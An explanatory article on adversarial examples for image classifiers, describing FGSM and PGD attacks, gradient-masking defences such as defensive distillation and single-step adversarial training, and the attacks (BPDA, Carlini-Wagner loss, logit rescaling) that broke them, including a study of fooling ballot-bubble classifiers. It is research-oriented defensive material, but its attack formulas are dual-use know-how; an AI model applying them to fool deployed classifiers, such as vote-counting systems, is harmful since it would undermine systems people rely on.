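# Defending against FGSM and PGD by hiding gradients: how the methods work and how they were broken

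## Adversarial examples, FGSM, PGD and the input gradient

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In images, the change can be too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, which changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, assigned to it.

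Attackers usually find such changes by computing how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moving every pixel in the direction that raises the error. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, does this in one step. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) does it in many small steps. Both methods need the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, so researchers have built many defences that flatten this gradient, make it unusable, mask it with noise or block access to it. Many of these defences scored well against FGSM and PGD but failed against attacks that other researchers designed to defeat them.

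### The classifier and its input gradient

An image classifier maps pixel values to class probabilities. CIFAR-10 is a research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so each input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model labels the image with the most probable class. With only two classes, a single logit s is enough, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns it into the probability of the first class.

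The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a model with weights θ does on an image x whose true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. The loss is 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 1.97 when it is 14%.

Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower it, while an attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker's calculation gives the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which computes the weight gradients during training, also computes the input gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

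The attacker's changes also need a limit, or any image could become any other. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed in any single pixel value (a limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the change). On CIFAR-10 the standard budget is 8/255, about 0.031, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it is usually 4/255. An image x′ is an adversarial example for x if no pixel value differs by more than ε and the model gives x′ a wrong label. The budget is a rough substitute for requiring that the two images look the same to a person, which nobody can write down as a formula.

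Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly without any attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. If that attack fails on an image, a better search might still find a perturbation within the same budget that fools the model. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes the bound loose.

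Researchers also state what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines the white-box setting as one in which the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the full design of the defence, but not the random numbers that a randomised defence will draw at test time. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

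### FGSM: one step to the edge of the budget

FGSM computes the adversarial image as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss against the true label, and backpropagates to the pixels. The sign function then replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Multiplying by ε and adding the result to the image moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by ε, the largest change allowed, in the direction that raises the loss. In practice the attacker also clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1.

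FGSM discards the size of each derivative because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so a large change in one pixel does not reduce how much another can change. FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the pixels near x. If the loss were linear, the best attack would change even the least influential pixel by the full amount allowed.

A linear model with two classes shows how much these small pushes add up to. Let its score be s = w·x + b, with 3,072 inputs and weights whose average absolute size is 0.05. Take an image of the first class with a score of +3, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 95%. The input gradient is −(1 − p)·w, where p is the probability of the true class, so its sign is the opposite of the sign of the weights. FGSM subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel lowers the score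 by ε times the size of its weight, and together they lower it by

ε × 0.05 × 3,072 = (8/255) × 153.6 ≈ 4.8

The score falls from +3 to about −1.8, and the probability of the correct class from 95% to 14%. (This leaves out pixels that are already fully black or white and cannot move further.)

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general form of this sum as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change in each pixel stays fixed. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every weight in the example has size 0.05 and each pixel moves by +ε or −ε at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.09, roughly a fiftieth of the FGSM effect.

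FGSM is just as damaging to real linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of small greyscale digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images at ε = 0.25. That budget is far larger than 8/255, but MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the altered ones. At the same budget, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images with an average confidence of 97.6%. The researchers' explanation is that designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train, so an attack that is exact for a linear model also works on them.

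### PGD: many steps and a projection

PGD drops the assumption that one gradient is good for the whole journey. It starts at a random point x⁰ within the budget around x and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image xᵗ and moves every pixel by a small amount α, typically 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has changed by more than the budget back to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel started at 0.500 and the budget is 0.031, the projection changes a value of 0.536 to 0.531. The attacker often repeats the procedure from several random starting points (restarts) and counts the attack as successful if any run produces a wrong label.

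On the linear model above, PGD's extra steps gain nothing, because it ends at x − ε·sign(w), the same image that FGSM reaches in one step. The gradient is −(1 − p)·w at every point, so its size grows as the attack lowers p, but its signs never change. PGD uses only the signs, so every step pushes each pixel in the same direction, against its weight. With steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, PGD reaches the final image in four steps from the original image, or in eight from the worst random start, where a pixel begins at the opposite limit. The projection then cancels every further step.

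PGD's advantage over FGSM comes entirely from the curvature of the loss. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, and the sign of a derivative can flip as the image changes. Suppose the loss rises for the first 3/255 of a move and then falls. FGSM goes straight to 8/255 and overshoots the peak, while PGD turns back after two steps because the gradient has reversed. The random start helps in a similar way, since the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the region around it.

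In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) compared FGSM and PGD on networks they had trained to resist attack. Their CIFAR-10 model was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Their MNIST model, at ε = 0.3, was 95.6% accurate under FGSM, 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts.

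The same paper gives the main argument for treating PGD as a reliable test. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and compared where the runs ended. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, and no run reached a much higher loss than the rest. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find perturbations with a much higher loss than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. The conjecture also covers only attacks that use gradients, on networks whose gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples.

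### What hiding the gradient leaves in place

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no useful gradient because it copies the label of the most similar training image. Attackers had already fooled such classifiers by making adversarial examples on a smoothed version and using them against the original.

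Athalye and colleagues later gave the name obfuscated gradients to masking that follows from the way the designer built the defence, and they divided it into three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the defence includes an operation with no usable derivative or causes numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the network or the input.
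- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow out of control, because the defence chains so many computations that it behaves like an extremely deep network.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. They used techniques such as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which replaces a non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random draws.

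The linear model shows why these defences could fail so badly. Suppose its designer rounds the score to the nearest whole number before turning it into a probability. The example image still scores +3, and the model labels clean images almost as before. A tiny change in a pixel now leaves the rounded score unchanged, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere. FGSM computes sign(0) = 0 for each pixel and returns the original image. PGD stays at its random starting point. A researcher testing the model with these two attacks would report a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy.

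Yet the image x − ε·sign(w) still lies within the budget. Its score now rounds to −2, which gives the correct class a probability of 12%. Whether an image is an adversarial example depends only on the label the model gives it, and rounding did not change that label. The attacker needed the gradient only to find the image. Papernot and colleagues similarly noted that when defenders keep their gradients secret, an attacker can learn in some other way which input changes affect the model most, and the attack then works as before.

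An attacker can make adversarial examples on another model with usable gradients and transfer them to the defended one. An attacker can also estimate the gradient from the defended model's outputs, or search without a gradient. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient, to find images on which robust classifiers disagree.

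### PGD adversarial training as the baseline

Papernot and colleagues concluded that defenders should aim at perturbations of a real, finite size instead of smoothing the model in a tiny neighbourhood of each image. PGD adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, does this by making the attack part of the training. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training picks them to minimise the average loss on the worst image within the budget:

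minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, while the defender chooses weights to minimise the resulting loss. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses PGD to approximate it. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights as usual on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that an update at the worst perturbation also makes progress on the combined problem. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

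They trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. The network had to be large, because small networks trained this way could end up giving every image the same label. The wide network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the twenty-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. Attacks that used a separately trained copy of the network were less effective, and accuracy under them was at least 64.2%. This difference is expected when a model's own gradients are informative, because an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without.

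When Athalye and colleagues tested this model in 2018, they measured 47% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and could not weaken the original claim. They found no sign of obfuscated gradients. Later attacks have lowered the accuracy only slightly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists the model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and a black-box search. AutoAttack needs no tuning, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says it is still the leaderboard's standard tool.

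The best models today use the same basic method with far more data and computation. The model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) ranks first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its training used 300 million synthetic images, ten PGD steps per image and a loss that balances clean against adversarial performance. With ten PGD steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) builds on the same recipe and calls it the state of the art.

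The leaderboard has changed little since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 list in July 2026, none newer than 2024. The list lacks at least one stronger result. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used adversarial training on a vision transformer and reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. The models at the top of the list are convolutional networks, a different type.

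| CIFAR-10 model, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Bunzel ranks the entries by their AutoAttack score, which puts a different model first, at 75.28%. That model adds an operator from *MeanSparse* (2024) to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues after training. The operator blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average value, so its gradient is zero there. The model appeared to improve on the original network because the attack was weaker. With BPDA in the attack, RobustBench records 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without the operator.

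Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared each CIFAR-10 model on the list with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture and found that clean accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points. Attacks also tend to succeed more often on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading entry on RobustBench has 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy. Athalye and colleagues called adversarial training on ImageNet difficult in 2018, but Reznik and colleagues have since worked with an ImageNet model that scores 79.7% clean and 62.3% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 images, at the smaller budget of 4/255.

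More computation alone will probably not close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They then showed people the images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off at about 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, a perturbation within the 8/255 budget had changed the 32-by-32 image so much that the original label no longer fitted. A model that gives such an image the same label as people do can therefore be marked wrong.

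## Defensive distillation: flattening the gradient

Defensive distillation trains a classifier so that its output hardly responds to small changes in the image. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from ordinary distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one's predictions so that the small network can run on modest hardware. They kept the two networks the same size and aimed for resistance to attack instead. In practice, the method made the gradient zero but did not remove the adversarial examples.

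### How the defence works

The method relies on the temperature T, a number that divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature pulls the probabilities together. If one of ten logits leads the other nine by 5, its class gets a probability of 94% at T = 1 but only about 10% at T = 100. Training has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
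2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the same images, using the soft labels and the same temperature.
4. Deploy the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why this should help. Soft labels contain information about which classes resemble each other, so training on them should make the second network less likely to become overconfident about ambiguous images. They also showed that, for fixed logits, the derivative of each probability with respect to each pixel shrinks as T rises. They expected the weights to keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature was reset to 1, but called this an intuition that needed further analysis.

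The researchers tested the defence with the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels a lot instead of all of them a little. It uses derivatives to rank the pixels by their influence on the classes, then sets the most influential ones to an extreme value. For each of 100 test images, the researchers targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn and let the attack change up to 112 input values. Distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. At every temperature they tried, accuracy on clean images stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the ordinary networks' accuracy, which was 99.51% on MNIST and 80.95% on CIFAR-10.

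*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also cut FGSM's success rate on MNIST at ε = 0.3 from 88.03% to under 1.5%. The paper that introduced the defence had said it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

### Why the gradient became zero

For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the true label, pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Backpropagation multiplies these differences by the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels:

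∇ₓL = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) · ∇ₓzᵢ

If every difference is zero, the input gradient is zero too, however strongly the pixels affect the logits.

The argument from fixed logits fails because training changes the logits. At T = 100 the softmax receives each logit divided by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. Suppose the true class's logit is 500 higher than each of the nine others. During training, dividing by T reduces that gap to 5, and the softmax gives the true class a probability of 94%. The differences are then about −0.057 for the true class and +0.006 for each of the others, which are large enough to use.

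At T = 1 the softmax uses the full lead of 500. Software usually subtracts the largest logit first, so the true class contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum and each other class contributes e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores e⁻⁵⁰⁰ as zero. The true class gets a probability of exactly 1, every other class gets exactly 0, and all ten differences become zero. FGSM and PGD then stall, as they did on the rounded linear model. JSMA, which Papernot and colleagues had run on the probabilities, also stalls because the derivatives of the probabilities are zero too.

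A much smaller lead can remove part of the gradient. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated that in 32-bit arithmetic the true-class difference becomes zero once that class leads the rest combined by about 16.6. The format has much finer steps near 0 than near 1, so the sum 1 + e⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1, but the other differences stay nonzero until the lead reaches about 88, or about 103 on hardware that keeps the very smallest numbers. Between those leads, the attacker's gradient still pushes the wrong classes up but no longer pushes the right one down.

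Measurements on distilled networks fit this account. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. Using 32-bit arithmetic, Papernot and colleagues had already found that the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for a distilled network, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of a smoother model.

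### Attacking the logits

Carlini and Wagner's first attack was a slightly modified version of JSMA. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradient, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On distilled MNIST networks, the modified attack produced the target label for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network, although they noted that they had tuned it for distilled networks.

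JSMA can also take its derivatives from the logits, as its original version did, but Carlini and Wagner explained that this version fails on distilled networks for a different reason. This version treats all logit changes as equally important. If changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 and another class's logit by 15, JSMA rejects the pixel, even if the other class's probability stays practically zero. The larger logits of a distilled network make these irrelevant changes larger too.

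A month later they published a more general attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the smallest change that produces a target label t by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − zₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the new image x′ close to the original. In the second, f measures how far the target's logit is below the largest other logit. Because f uses the logits directly, its derivative with respect to them is +1 for that other class and −1 for the target, whether the gap is 5 or 500. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the two logits are equal, and a larger κ makes the attack continue until the network misclassifies the image with more confidence. The attacker searches for the smallest constant c that still produces the target label. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack sets x′ = ½(tanh(w)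 + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value.

They compared seven versions of f. Cross-entropy, the most common choice in earlier work, needed the largest changes to the image. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and about a million times larger near the adversarial one, so no single value of c works for the whole search.

The attack succeeded on 100% of images against both ordinary and distilled networks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when the researchers picked the hardest target class for each image. They counted an attack as successful no matter how much it changed the image, so the size of the change is a better measure of what distillation achieved. The table gives the average change for randomly chosen target classes.

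| Average size of a successful change | Ordinary network | Distilled, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, largest change to any pixel value | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, largest change to any pixel value | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no value, which is fair for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, distillation nearly doubled the size of the changes the attacker needed, but the average of 0.023 is still within the standard budget of 0.031. Raising the temperature did not help either. When they trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, JSMA failed more often as the temperature rose, but the average distance to the nearest adversarial example their own attack found had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

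Dividing the logits by T restores the gradient, but FGSM still failed against distilled networks after this change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Numerical zeros therefore account for most of the defence's apparent success, but perhaps not all of it. Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients, by transferring high-confidence adversarial examples from an ordinary network.

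The defence's designers acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017) that attackers could now evade it and that it had destroyed the gradients instead of reducing the model's errors. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and trains the second network to put uncertain images in an extra "outlier" class. They described their evaluation as preliminary and tested only on MNIST, where clean accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network.

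### The same fault without a defence

Ordinary training can also produce logits this large. Barron and colleagues explain that a network that already classifies its training images correctly can still lower its loss by increasing the gap between the true class's logit and the others. On an easy task, this gap can grow until the gradient is no longer useful to an attacker.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found this in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They assume the attacker is a compromised printing company that wants a bubble that looks blank to count as a vote. They trained six common types of model, from a linear support vector machine (SVM) with 2,001 parameters to vision transformers with more than 56 million. None of the models came from a real vote-counting machine. One training set held 42,679 greyscale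 images of clearly blank or filled bubbles, and a larger one added 423,703 synthetic borderline marks. They also made colour versions of both sets.

None of the models had a defence, but PGD often had no gradient to follow. The researchers took 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles and recorded the gradient at PGD's first step. A ResNet-20 (a convolutional network) trained on the smaller set had a zero gradient for all 1,000 images. A simpler three-layer convolutional network had a zero gradient for all the filled bubbles and none of the blank ones. The SVM had no zero gradients.

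The researchers traced the zeros to the softmax by recomputing the last layer by hand. For one borderline mark, the ResNet-20's two logits were 49.218 and −48.582, a gap of 97.8. The second class should have had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the calculation returned zero. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, which gave the second class a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, large enough for a nonzero gradient. The researchers added that the shorter number format Nvidia chips use for some calculations can make zeros more frequent.

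To fix the attack, they replaced cross-entropy with a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss from AutoAttack. The original DLR divides the difference between the true class's logit and the highest other logit by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. A ballot classifier has only two classes, and so no third-highest logit, so they dropped the denominator. The resulting loss is the difference between the two logits, an untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's objective.

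They then ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with each loss. At a budget of 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other, so a correct attack should bring accuracy to zero. These are the robust accuracies of models trained on the larger greyscale set:

| Model | 8/255, cross-entropy | 8/255, logit difference | 255/255, cross-entropy | 255/255, logit difference |
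|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three-layer network | 82.5% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 45.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | 30.4% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |
| CaiT transformer | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins transformer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Switching to the logit difference had the largest effect on the ResNet-20, whose accuracy at 4/255 fell from 16.8% under cross-entropy to zero. But a zero gradient does not prove that a nearby adversarial example exists. The ResNet-20 trained on the smaller set kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 under both losses, and its accuracy under the logit difference reached zero only at 255/255.

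Printing and scanning weakened the attack considerably. At 16/255, which the researchers judged invisible on paper, the SVM misclassified every altered blank bubble as filled. CaiT misclassified 86.4% of them, Twins 15.6% and the ResNet-20 3.8%, while the other two networks made no errors. The researchers calculated that even an attack that works on 10% of the bubbles could reverse a two-point margin if 12% of voters leave that contest blank. This assumes that every ballot has the altered bubble and that 30% of voters whose ballots then show two votes submit them anyway.

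Barron and colleagues propose rewriting the softmax calculation so that it never adds a tiny number to 1. This keeps the true-class difference accurate up to a lead of about 88. It would repair the half gradient, but not the zeros at gaps of 97.8 or 500.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead rescale the logits at every attack step according to the current gap between the two largest. This extends Carlini and Wagner's division by T to networks with no known temperature. Rescaling had the largest effect on a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets, where it lowered robust accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy from 79.12% to 40.12%. The Carlini-Wagner loss gave 40.07%.

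On most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, rescaling lowered measured accuracy by only one to three percentage points. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to smaller rounding errors. But rescaling also changes how much each rival class contributes to the gradient, so some of the drop may come from a better search direction. The Carlini-Wagner loss uses only two classes at a time, and on a few of these networks it produced slightly weaker attacks than cross-entropy.

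## Training on single-step attacks: a defence that learns to mislead the gradient

FGSM adversarial training attacks each training image with FGSM and trains the network on the result with the correct label. It is older than PGD adversarial training and takes less compute. It was not designed to hide the gradient, and it leaves the network architecture and the softmax unchanged. But it often produced networks whose gradients misled one-step attacks, while multi-step attacks still fooled them almost every time. Researchers later found ways to prevent this, and the best repaired versions are now nearly as robust as PGD training and take about 40% of the time.

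### Training on FGSM images

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the method in the paper that introduced FGSM. They trained on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM version:

½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

The program recomputes the FGSM images at every training step, so they always target the current weights. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, this training cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that error rate above 86%. FGSM training also lowered the error rate on clean images, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

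The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM images computed on an ordinary network, slightly more than the 17.9% of those computed on itself. Direct attacks normally do at least as well as transferred ones, so this was an early hint of gradient masking.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, on ImageNet using a one-step attack. The attack steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, instead of away from the true class. With pixel changes of up to 16/255, this training raised accuracy under the attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the 77.6% on clean images. Under the iterative version of the attack, the trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

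Kurakin and colleagues also found an effect they called label leaking. Networks trained and tested on ordinary FGSM images classified the attacked images more accurately than the clean ones. FGSM uses the true label in a simple rule to compute the perturbation, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label or took many steps. They therefore advised against testing robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label.

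### How the loss can fall without robustness

The training loss on FGSM images is low if either no perturbation within the budget does much harm, or harmful perturbations exist but FGSM fails to find them. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues called the second outcome a degenerate minimum. It is possible because the network's weights determine both which perturbation FGSM produces and how the network responds to it.

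An invented example shows how this can happen. It has one pixel, two classes and a budget of 8/255, and the table gives the loss of two models as the pixel changes.

| Change to the pixel, in 255ths | −8 | −4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the robust model | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Loss of the curved model | 1.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

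At the original image, both losses rise to the right, so FGSM adds 8/255. For the robust model, this is the worst point in the budget, but the model still gives the correct class a probability of 88%. For the curved model, FGSM jumps over a small bump at +1 and lands where the loss is lower than on the clean image. The harmful change is in the other direction, at −8, where the correct class has a probability of only 27%.

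The training objective averages the loss at 0 and the loss at the FGSM point. This gives 0.09 for the robust model and 0.03 for the curved one, so by this measure the curved model is better.

An attacker can defeat the curved model by moving the pixel 4/255 in a random direction before computing the gradient. If the pixel moved left, the loss rises to the left, and the remaining 4/255 takes it to −8. If it moved right, the gradient step moves it back to 0 and the attack fails. PGD also reaches −8 from any random start to the left of −1, so a few restarts are enough.

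### Evidence from ImageNet networks

Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on single-step attacks. A single-step attack achieved 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on Kurakin's network. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

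The trained network's gradient had become a poor guide to the loss further away from the input. Its average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 on the ordinary network, whereas in defensive distillation the gradient had vanished.

Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They gave an ordinary Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v3. The trained network had therefore made the attack itself weaker, rather than only learning to recognise it.

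The researchers then added the random step to the attack:

x′ = x + α · sign(r), where r is random noise

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))

They called this R+FGSM and set α to half the budget. On ImageNet they used the version that steps towards the least likely class. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256. "Transferred" means the most damaging one-step attack computed on another network.

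| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary training | Inception v3, one-step training | Inception ResNet v2, one-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred | 43.8% | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

The direct attack was much stronger than the transferred one against the ordinary network, but weaker against both trained networks. On the trained Inception v3, the random step even worked better than a first step along the gradient.

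Training on the random-step attack did not solve the problem. A small MNIST network trained this way was more than 90% accurate under that attack but 18.0% accurate under 20 steps of PGD.

### Taking the perturbations from other networks

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which computes some of the training perturbations on other networks whose weights are already fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken these perturbations by curving its own loss. For each batch, the program chooses either the current network or one of the fixed ones, and replaces half the images with versions attacked using that network.

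To test the method, they transferred several attacks from networks that had played no part in the training and recorded the highest error rate that any of them caused. For Inception v3, this rate fell from 40.8% with ordinary one-step training to 33.4% with three fixed networks as extra sources of attacks. For Inception ResNet v2, it fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. Error on unmodified images rose from 22.0% to 24.2% for Inception v3 and from 19.8% to 20.2% for Inception ResNet v2. The Inception ResNet v2 model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defences.

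Ensemble adversarial training helped little against white-box attackers, who know the weights. Error rates under the iterative and random-step attacks were about the same as before. The method is therefore a partial defence, useful mainly against transferred attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Changing where the training attack starts produced a white-box defence that needed little computation. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks only on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255 and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Plain FGSM training gave 85.18% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. They then started each training attack at a random point within the budget, took a step of 10/255 and clipped any pixel change that exceeded the budget. This gave 83.81% clean and 46.06% robust accuracy.

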